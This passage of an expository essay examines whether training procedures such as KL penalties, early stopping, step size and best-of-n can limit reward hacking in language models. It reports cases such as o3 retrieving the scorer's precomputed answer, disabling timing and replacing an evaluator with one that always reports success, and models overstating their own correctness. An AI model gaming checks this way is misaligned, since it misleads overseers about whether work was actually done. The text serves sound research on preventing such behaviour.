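# Can the optimizer, rather than the objective, limit reward hacking?

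## Reward hacking and how models are trained on a reward

Reward hacking happens when training raises a model's score through behaviour that its designers did not want. Designers usually want something hard to write down, so they train on something they can measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives some common examples. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (short programs that run a piece of code and check the result) stands in for code that works. The usual remedy is a better measure, but better measures take time and money, and for some goals nobody knows how to build one. Researchers have therefore also looked at the procedure that turns scores into changes in the model. How far can that procedure limit reward hacking while the score stays wrong?

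The true reward is a score for what the designers want, and is usually unavailable during training. The proxy reward is the score that training uses instead. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while leaving the true reward unchanged or lowering it. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Some researchers, including those at DeepMind (2020), prefer the term "specification gaming".

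OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI assumed that hitting targets would go along with progress round the course. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind describes the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn, but in this game it changed which behaviour earned the most reward.

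OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case in language models. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which ChatGPT users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward favoured answers with the creature words over answers to the same task without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The habit also grew in answers given without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's outputs as training examples helped spread it.

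Rogero calls this reward hacking, though OpenAI does not. The term seems to fit, because the designers wanted a playful style and the word "goblin" raised the playfulness score whether or not it improved the answer. To fix the problem, OpenAI removed the faulty reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data.

### One round of training

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Reinforcement learning can therefore treat the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and adjust those probabilities based on the outputs' scores.

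The Chinese company DeepSeek gives the details of one such procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In each training step for its model R1-Zero, the procedure takes 32 questions and 16 sampled answers to each, 512 answers in all. A program scores every answer, mainly on whether the final result is correct. The procedure then compares each score $r_i$ with the others for the same question and computes an "advantage":

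$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. The update changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in roughly the direction

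$$\sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y_i$ to question $x$. In words, answers that scored above average become more likely and answers that scored below average become less likely. DeepSeek repeated the step 10,400 times.

This sum does not depend on how an answer earned its score. If three of the four successful answers solved the problem and the fourth exploited a bug in the scoring program, all four get the same +1.73, and training makes the exploit more likely along with the solutions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls reinforcement learning "a very strong optimizer" that extracts every available increase in reward from its environment.

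Training methods that work this way are called policy-gradient methods, and according to *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), they are the most common choice for reinforcement learning on language models. Two widely used versions are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). PPO typically trains a second network, the value model, to predict from a partial answer how much reward will follow, and uses that prediction as the baseline. The value model is often about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to the memory and compute needed for training. GRPO, which DeepSeek used, drops the value model and uses the group's mean score as the baseline, as in the example above. Both methods limit the gain from changing the policy in a single update, and both commonly add a KL penalty for moving away from a reference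 policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

### Where the proxy reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a **reward model**. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and a network learns from these comparisons to score answers by predicting that preference. Errors can enter at either stage. People may prefer an answer that flatters them to one that corrects them. Because the network learns from a limited set of comparisons, it can also learn to reward any answer with a feature that happened to go with preferred answers, such as length or a confident tone. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites the sycophancy of OpenAI's chat models as a sign that the problem persists despite many attempted fixes. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made the model validate nearly anything its users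 said, and OpenAI withdrew it after three days. Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

A **rule-based check** replaces the learned network with a program that always returns the same result for the same output. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists the usual kinds: unit tests, answer verifiers, theorem provers and formal verification tools. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that DeepSeek chose rules for R1-Zero because its researchers had seen reward hacking with learned reward models in large training runs.

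Rules can fail too, in at least two ways. A check may cover less than the task does. For example, a test suite tries only some inputs, and matching a final number doesn't test the reasoning behind it. The answer may also be a program that can interfere with the check. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several cases in which OpenAI's model o3 interfered this way. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had asked o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. The code o3 wrote searched the running scoring program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the mechanism the timing depended on, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. On another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with a function that always reported success.

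The rate of reward hacking varied widely. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, and in every run on one task from another set, where the model could read the whole scoring function. Misunderstanding the user does not explain all of these cases. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan to retrieve the precomputed answer adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" each time.

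These were evaluations, not training, so o3's scores did not affect its parameters. METR takes the behaviour as evidence of what earlier training had rewarded. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models in an environment built so that the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover it, searching the code repository's history, then the version-control system's stored objects, then the rest of the file system. Gui similarly argues that the models had learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak the answer, though this is an inference because Gui did not observe those training runs. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* gives more direct evidence from language models trained in four small environments with deliberate loopholes. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes, for instance by copying text to raise an automatic metric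 or by altering an exposed score field, and sometimes their ordinary performance scores held steady or improved meanwhile.

The remaining source is **another model acting as judge**, a general-purpose language model that grades answers by following written instructions. A judge can grade work that no simple rule covers, and it is cheaper than asking people. But it has its own biases, and it may score a persuasive answer as highly as a correct one. METR expects models to optimize for convincing the judge in such settings, much as o3 exploited scoring code. One of the four environments in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* used self-evaluation, and models trained there learned to overstate the correctness of their answers.

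In practice the sources mix. DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness learned from the verdicts of the company's earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than people's. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers had this judge compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, because an answer's position can sway the verdict. They kept only the pairs with a clear preference and made sure that preferred and rejected answers were similar in length across the whole dataset. Even so, when they trained against the resulting reward model, the reward rose while performance on programming contest problems from the site Codeforces fell. In the final recipe, they used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning.

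### How far a policy has moved

The standard measure of how far training has moved a policy is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a trained policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Computing the KL divergence means drawing outputs from the trained policy, dividing each output's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

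Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. If the trained policy gives A 90% of the time, its divergence from the reference policy is $0.9 \log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats. If it always gave A, the divergence would be $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. The divergence is larger when the trained policy favors answers that were rare under the reference policy. Always giving one particular answer that had a probability of one in a thousand results in a divergence of $\log 1000$, about 6.9 nats. If the trained policy can give an answer that the reference policy never could, the divergence is infinite. The divergence doesn't measure quality, so the move from 50% to 90% produces the same 0.37 nats whether A is a good answer or a hack.

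KL divergence also makes it possible to place a much simpler method on the same scale. Best-of-n draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It changes no parameters, but it does produce a new policy, because high-scoring answers now come out more often than before. The usual formula for its divergence from the reference policy is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

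Each answer has a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. A single draw has a uniformly distributed rank. The best of $n$ draws has a rank below $t$ only if all $n$ do, which happens with probability $t^n$, so its density is $n t^{n-1}$. An answer of rank $u$ is therefore $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely under best-of-$n$ as under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ over the winning answers, which is $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$ for the winner, this equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

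The divergence grows slowly with n, from about 1.8 nats at n = 16 to 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Once n is large, each doubling adds roughly 0.7 nats. Even at n = 60,000, the largest value Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the divergence is only 10 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers have treated it as exact. Its counterexample again has two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only when all n draws produce it, with probability $1/2^n$, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The derivation above treats ranks as continuous, which is a poor approximation with only two answers. The paper also shows that the formula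 is close to the true divergence when each output is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat. For moderate n, this is generally true of long pieces of text but not of one-word answers.

### Two answers

In its post about the boat, OpenAI asked for algorithms that do not try to subvert their environment and for goals specified so well that an agent cannot misinterpret them. Researchers have since disagreed about how much the algorithms alone can limit reward hacking.

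One answer is that a wrong reward must be fixed, because capable training will exploit any error left in it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* comes close to this view. It concludes that reward hacking is "a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models" and does not depend on specific training choices.

The other is that a suitable training procedure can keep a reward from being exploited even though the reward stays wrong. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a version of this: if training keeps the policy close enough to a reference policy, it can provably increase the true reward without access to it.

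## Where the objective ends and the optimizer begins

How far the optimizer can limit reward hacking depends partly on what counts as the optimizer. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to maximize, including any penalty term. The optimizer is the procedure that changes the model, including how it samples, what step it takes and in which space, and when it stops. A method is part of the objective if it appears in the formula that training maximizes, and part of the optimizer if it doesn't, but a change to either can often produce the same effect.

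### One limit, written two ways

The KL penalty belongs to the objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the penalized objective as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the reward that each nat of divergence costs. They show that the policy with the highest value is

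$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Each answer keeps its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Now suppose the objective is the reward alone, and the procedure may not move the policy more than $\Delta$ nats from the reference policy. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that this problem also has a single best policy, which has the same form, with the exponential factor just strong enough for the divergence to equal $\Delta$. An appendix to *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives a similar proof.

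The Lagrange multiplier links the two versions. It is the extra expected reward per nat from loosening the limit slightly, and a penalty with $\beta$ set to this value leads to the same policy as the limit. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and A scores 1 while B scores 0. Under a limit of 0.37 nats, the best policy gives A 90% of the time. Under a penalty, A is $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as B, and this ratio is 9 when $\beta$ is about 0.46. At that point, a further 0.01 nats would raise both the expected reward and the penalty by about 0.0046, so the reward minus the penalty would not improve.

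Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, work out when a limit can be replaced by a penalty in a closely related problem, where the limit applies to how often a model expresses each of several perspectives. Some policy must satisfy the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The reference policy does so for any KL limit above zero. If the policy that would be best without the limit already satisfies it, the penalty's multiplier is zero. A limit of exactly zero generally corresponds to no finite penalty. Their proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution over answers, but a given network can represent only some of these.

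The equivalence also holds for only one reward at a time. If A's score doubles to 2, the policy still gives A 90% of the time under the limit, but about 99% of the time under the same penalty. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a practical consequence. The theory behind an earlier method, trust region policy optimization, suggested a penalty on how far each update moves the policy, but the method used a hard limit because no single $\beta$ worked well across problems, or even throughout one problem. The paper also tests a version that keeps the penalty in the objective but lets the training procedure change it. The procedure doubles $\beta$ when an update moves the policy more than 1.5 times the target distance and halves it when the update moves the policy less than the target divided by 1.5.

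Even PPO's clipping can be written as a KL penalty. Clipping removes the gain from changing an output's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in one update. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that the gradient of the clipped objective is exactly that of a KL penalty with a separate strength for each sample. The strength is zero for most samples, and past the clipping boundary it takes whatever value cancels the gradient. The equivalence is limited, because the strengths change with the policy at every step and so don't come from a fixed objective. For outputs that scored above average, they are also negative, which formally turns the penalty into a bonus.

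### Early stopping as a penalty on large weights

Early stopping changes only the point at which training ends, but it acts much like a penalty in least squares, which fits a linear model by minimizing its squared error, a loss that is quadratic in the weights. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared early stopping with ridge regression, which adds $\lambda$ times the squared size of the weights to the loss.

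The problem splits into independent directions, each with its own curvature $s$. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent with very small steps has covered a fraction $1 - e^{-ts}$ of the distance to the full solution by time $t$ (the number of steps times their size). Ridge regression covers $s/(s+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1/t$ the two behave alike:

| $ts$ | Early stopping | Ridge regression |
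|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 91% |

Early stopping and ridge regression both shrink the weights most along directions of low curvature, which the data determine least precisely. Ali and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression at the matching $\lambda$. They also found a penalty that matches early stopping exactly, with strength $s/(e^{ts}-1)$ in a direction with curvature $s$. This strength falls to zero as the training time $t$ grows, whereas ridge regression keeps $\lambda$ fixed. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) extends the exact match to arbitrary learning-rate schedules.

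Fine-tuning starts from trained weights rather than zero, so the corresponding penalty would be on distance from those weights. But a language model's reward is not quadratic in its weights, so stopping early may not act like such a penalty. Dierking and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism, and varied both the length of training and the strength of the KL penalty. They then told the models to take each side in turn and answer in their own words. On a seven-point scale, the average score for following these instructions, over both sides, fell from 6.28 to between 4.30 and 5.50. The score fell further with longer training and, if anything, with stronger penalties. Training for less time and penalizing more were therefore not interchangeable in that experiment.

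### The extra term in finite steps

The size of each step has an effect of its own. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, studied ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly replaces the parameters $\theta$ with $\theta - h\nabla E(\theta)$, where $E$ is the loss and $h$ the step size. With infinitely small steps, the parameters would follow a smooth path that turns as the gradient changes. A finite step goes straight, in the direction of the gradient where it began, and so it leaves that path. Barrett and Dherin asked which loss has a smooth path that passes closer to where the finite steps land. To first order in $h$, the answer is

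$$\widetilde{E}(\theta) = E(\theta) + \frac{h}{4}\,\|\nabla E(\theta)\|^2.$$

The correction comes from comparing the smooth path with the finite step. Over a time $h$, the smooth path moves by $-h\nabla E + \frac{h^2}{2} H \nabla E$ plus smaller terms, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The finite step lacks the $H\nabla E$ term. Since $H\nabla E$ is half the gradient of $\|\nabla E\|^2$, adding $\frac{h}{4}\|\nabla E\|^2$ to the loss that the smooth path follows cancels this term.

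For example, let $E = \theta^2/2$ and start at $\theta = 1$ with $h = 0.1$. The finite step moves $\theta$ to 0.9. The smooth path reaches 0.9048 for the original loss and 0.9003 for the modified loss.

The extra term penalizes steep regions, even though it isn't written into the loss. It doesn't move the global minima, because the gradient is zero there, but it can change which of several minima a run reaches. Barrett and Dherin showed this with a model that has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and fits the data whenever the product $ab$ has the right value. The solutions form a curve, and runs with larger steps ended at points on it where the weights were smaller and the loss was flatter.

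The result holds only for moderate step sizes and gradients computed on the whole dataset, and the extra term does not help a run escape from a local minimum. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the same modified loss and extends the analysis to gradients computed on random batches. A more serious difficulty is that language models are usually trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each parameter's step. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) finds that Adam's extra term involves a different measure of the gradient's size and typically impedes reducing it. Plain gradient descent's tendency toward flat regions may therefore not carry over to language models.

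### Is every optimizer property an objective in disguise?

One objection to these results is that if a limit, a stopping time and a step size all amount to penalties, then every optimizer property is really part of the objective. A procedure would then limit reward hacking only because it amounts to a better objective, and it would be true by definition that a wrong reward must be fixed.

The strong form of the objection is false. In *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) studied stochastic gradient descent on convex (bowl-shaped) problems, where it provably learns well. They showed that no single penalty, fixed in advance, accounts for the solutions it reaches across problems. Broad classes of penalties fail even when the penalty may depend on the distribution of the data. They also remark that almost any plausible algorithm counts as biased towards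 something on a given distribution. So if the hidden objective may be anything, the objection is true but of very little use to a designer. The paper is about how well a model does on new data, not reward hacking, but the same logic applies.

Even where a translation exists, three questions still separate cases that matter for reward hacking.

A property belongs to the objective if it changes which solution is best, and to the optimizer if it changes only which solution is reached. A KL penalty can change which policy is best, while step size can affect only which policy training reaches. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) draws a similar line between the policies that a method can represent and those that a particular optimizer finds. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives an example of the optimizer's effect. It found that, among the many policies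 that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to reach those closest in KL divergence to the starting model, even without a KL term.

Whether a method changes the best available solution doesn't depend on whether it is written into the objective. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) subtracts a gradient-norm term from the objective, but in its exact form this term doesn't change the best solution, because the gradient is zero at a maximum. A hard KL limit does change the best available solution, even though it appears nowhere in the objective.

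One test is whether a method's effect would survive unlimited training. Early stopping fails by definition. Limits on the size of each update also fail, since many small steps can go as far as one large step. A KL penalty passes in theory because it changes which policy is best, but real runs often end well before they reach that policy. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in image generators a KL penalty mainly slowed training, and that runs with and without it showed similar hacking once they had reached similar rewards.

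One test is whether a part of the training method brings in information about what the designers want. A step size contains none, and neither does the way AdamW rescales updates. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without a KL term, AdamW makes practically the same updates when every reward is multiplied by 100. A reference policy does contain some information, because it learned from human text, and the outputs it rarely gives are often strange. The method in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds more by first training briefly on clean data, then keeping only the part of each later update that lies along the main directions of that warm-up. The proxy reward rose more slowly than in ordinary training, and the true reward was more stable.

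The last question seems the most important. A property that adds no information can't directly distinguish exploits from correct answers. It can help only if the two happen to differ in something the property is sensitive to, such as how rare they are or how sharply their reward depends on the parameters.

### An example with three answers

Suppose that a model can give three answers to a question:

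| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Exploit | 5 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.799999 |

The expected proxy reward is the probability of the correct answer plus five times the probability of the exploit. It starts at 0.200005, almost all of it from correct answers, and the expected true reward starts at 0.2. Moving probability from the wrong answer to the correct one raises both rewards, and a policy that always answers correctly gets 1 on each. The proxy reward can still rise from there, because every 0.01 of probability that moves from the correct answer to the exploit adds 0.04 to it and takes 0.01 from the true reward. Maximizing the proxy reward without limit therefore leads to a policy that always chooses the exploit, with a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of 0. Korbak and colleagues point out that, in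 general, the best policy without a penalty puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, however well training explores.

A KL penalty could change that endpoint, depending on $\beta$, because the exploit starts with a tiny probability and making it common would incur a large penalty. Early stopping, small steps and limited sampling all leave the exploit as the best answer. But with early stopping or small steps, training may end before the exploit becomes common, and with limited sampling, the run may never draw an answer that starts with a probability of one in a million.

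A preference among equally high-scoring solutions has no effect here once training runs to the end, because no other answer matches the top score of 5. It would matter if the proxy were a pass-or-fail check that gave both the correct answer and the exploit a 1. Every mixture of the two would then be optimal, and the mixture closest in KL divergence to the starting policy would keep that policy's ratio of 200,000 correct answers to each exploit.

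The example has no parameters, so it can't show whether the exploit is a flat or a sharp optimum, which depends on how the network produces its probabilities. If the exploit needs very precise parameter values, a method that scores a whole neighbourhood of parameters may settle on a lower but broader peak instead. Evolution strategies, which add random noise to the parameters and move them towards the noise that scored best, work this way when the size of the noise stays fixed. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses them to train language models with billions of parameters and reports less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning.

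Restricting which parameters can change could prevent the model from learning the exploit, but it could also prevent it from learning the correct answer. Restricting training to directions learned from clean data makes the first outcome more likely, provided that the clean data reward the correct answer and not the exploit.

The table below applies the three questions to each property. For limits and restrictions, "best" means best among the policies that remain available.

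| Property | Changes which solution is best? | Survives unlimited training? | Brings in information about what the designers want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty for leaving a reference policy | Yes | Yes | Some, through the reference policy |
| Hard limit on KL divergence from a reference policy | Yes | Yes | Some, through the reference policy |
| Early stopping | No | No | Only if someone chooses the stopping point by checking true quality |
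| Limits on the size of each update | No | No | No |
| Learning only from sampled outputs | No | Not in general, though an exploit may become too rare to sample | Some, through the starting policy |
| Best-of-n | No | Yes for a fixed n; fades as n grows | Some, through the reference policy |
| Finite step size | No | Only in the choice among equally good solutions | No |
| Gradient-norm penalty | No, in its exact form | Possibly, if steep regions keep the run away from the exploit | Only an assumption that the true reward is smooth |
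| Evolution strategies with fixed noise | Yes, if the exploit is a sharp optimum | Yes | No |
| Training only some of the parameters | Yes, if the exploit needs the others | Yes | No |
| Restricting updates to directions from clean data | Yes, if the exploit needs other directions | Yes, while the restriction lasts | Yes, through the clean data |

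## The argument that a wrong objective is exploited by any optimizer

Researchers usually make the case against relying on the optimizer informally. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls reward hacking "a recurring consequence of optimizing capable models against imperfect proxies" and expects the risk to grow with capability. Written out, the argument has three premises:

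1. The proxy reward and the true reward disagree about some of the available policies.
2. The policies with the highest proxy reward are among those where the disagreement does harm.
3. A good enough optimizer reaches those policies.

If all three hold, a change of optimizer can only delay the harm, and the only lasting remedy is a better objective.

### The two rewards disagree somewhere

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. They proved that over all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), every pair is hackable unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

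This is a very demanding standard, as a question with three possible answers shows:

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

The proxy ranks the answers correctly. But switching from a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time to one that always gives B raises the average proxy reward from 1.5 to 2 and lowers the average true reward from 1.5 to 1.

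Expected reward is a weighted sum of the answers' probabilities, so each reward has one direction of steepest improvement, which is the same at every policy. Unless two rewards share the same direction, some small shift in the probabilities raises one and lowers the other. For tasks with many steps, the same reasoning applies to how often a policy takes each action in each state.

Considering fewer policies doesn't necessarily help. The result holds for any set with "volume", meaning it contains some policy together with all small variations on it. Skalse and colleagues show that this includes the set of all policies whose proxy reward is within a fixed distance of the maximum, however small that distance. By the same reasoning, it includes the set of policies within a KL limit of a reference policy that gives every answer some probability. A KL limit can keep the damage small without making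 the proxy unhackable in this sense.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, as long as the set contains at least two policies that behave differently. Suppose the model must always give the same answer, so that only three policies remain. A proxy of 0 for A and 3 for both B and C is then unhackable because, although it doesn't distinguish B from C, it never ranks two policies in the wrong order.

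An optimizer that restricts the set of policies could therefore make a wrong reward safe. But the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and the designers' proxy may not be safe. In another example from the paper, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and its owner values each room equally. Rewarding the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe because cleaning the attic then gets a higher reward than cleaning both other rooms.

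Language models fall between these cases. A model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so the policies it can represent form a surface with no volume. The theorem about volume therefore doesn't apply, and Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite sets without volume, some that allow safe proxies and some that don't. Even so, disagreement between the proxy and true rewards is hard to avoid, because wherever their gradients point in different directions, some small change to the parameters raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

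The first premise is therefore almost always true, but it doesn't establish much. A pair can count as hackable even if the two rewards disagree only about policies that training is very unlikely to reach. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change, yet a policy that did, with low proxy reward and enormous true reward, would be enough to make the pair hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if a policy optimized for the proxy has lower true reward than a base policy. By that definition, fully optimizing the proxy in the table is harmless, because the best policy always gives C.

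Skalse and colleagues also reach a different conclusion from the argument. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that to prevent hacking in practice, designers must limit the set of policies, control the optimization, or give up optimizing rewards.

### The highest-scoring policies are harmful

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) provides the main theoretical support for the second premise. In its model, a person values several features of the world, all of which draw on a shared resource. A robot maximizes a proxy that omits at least one of these features. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted feature slightly, spend the freed resource on one in the proxy, and score higher.

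For example, suppose a coding agent divides 10 hours between making a program fast and making it secure. If it spends $x$ hours on speed and $y$ on security, the true reward is $\ln x + \ln y$, so each further hour on either adds less than the one before. The proxy measures only speed, $\ln x$.

| Hours on speed | Hours on security | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 2.20 |
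| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

At first, moving time from security to speed raises both the proxy reward and the true reward. After the even split, the proxy reward keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts, while the true reward falls by larger and larger ones. In the last row, the proxy reward rises by less than 0.01 and the true reward falls by about 2.3.

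Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true reward below any level one cares to name. The conditions are:

- The proxy is continuous, rises with every feature it includes and omits at least one.
- The person values every feature, and raising any feature uses up some of the resource.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Formally, the feasible states with at least a given true reward form a closed and bounded set.
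- An omitted feature can fall far enough.
- The robot brings the proxy reward to its highest attainable level, or raises it without limit if there is no such level.

The example meets these conditions if we measure each feature by the logarithm of the hours spent on it, and it shows why they matter. If a rule required at least one hour on security, the agent would stop at the third row, with the true reward no lower than at the start. If the true reward were $x + y$, every split of the 10 hours would be equally good, so ignoring security would not lower the true reward. Diminishing returns rule out this case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the third condition holds if, as each feature grows, its value per unit of resource never rises and shrinks towards zero. Their result assumes that the features contribute separately to value and resource use, and that the resources needed to increase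 a feature by a given amount never fall close to zero.

They write that the loss happens "regardless of the optimization algorithm", but this is because their robot, by definition, optimizes the proxy completely. The theorem therefore assumes the third premise and can't support it. Their remedies also rely partly on the optimizer. If the robot can leave the omitted features as they are, and the proxy values the other features correctly when the omitted ones stay at those levels, every gain in proxy reward is an equal gain in true reward. Or the person can keep replacing the proxy with one that covers the features that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between replacements. In this model, a speed limit alone wouldn't be enough, because the objective also has to change.

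A proxy that leaves nothing out can also make an agent abandon the goal if the reward is slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that matches the true reward except that it gives a little credit for an intermediate state on the way to the goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward $M$ but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a long time. If each step spent waiting in the intermediate state earns $M/20$, the best policy for the proxy is to wait there forever. With $M$ at 100 and each success taking up 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 per step and waiting earns 5.

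### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Other kinds of error do less damage. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and not all of them make the true reward fall.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, each with a standard normal distribution. An output with a proxy reward of 4 then has an expected true reward of 2. The proxy overstates how good the output is, but choosing an output with a higher proxy reward still raises the expected true reward.

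This reassuring result depends on how often extreme errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error's distribution determines which form applies, and that long tails favour Goodhart effects.

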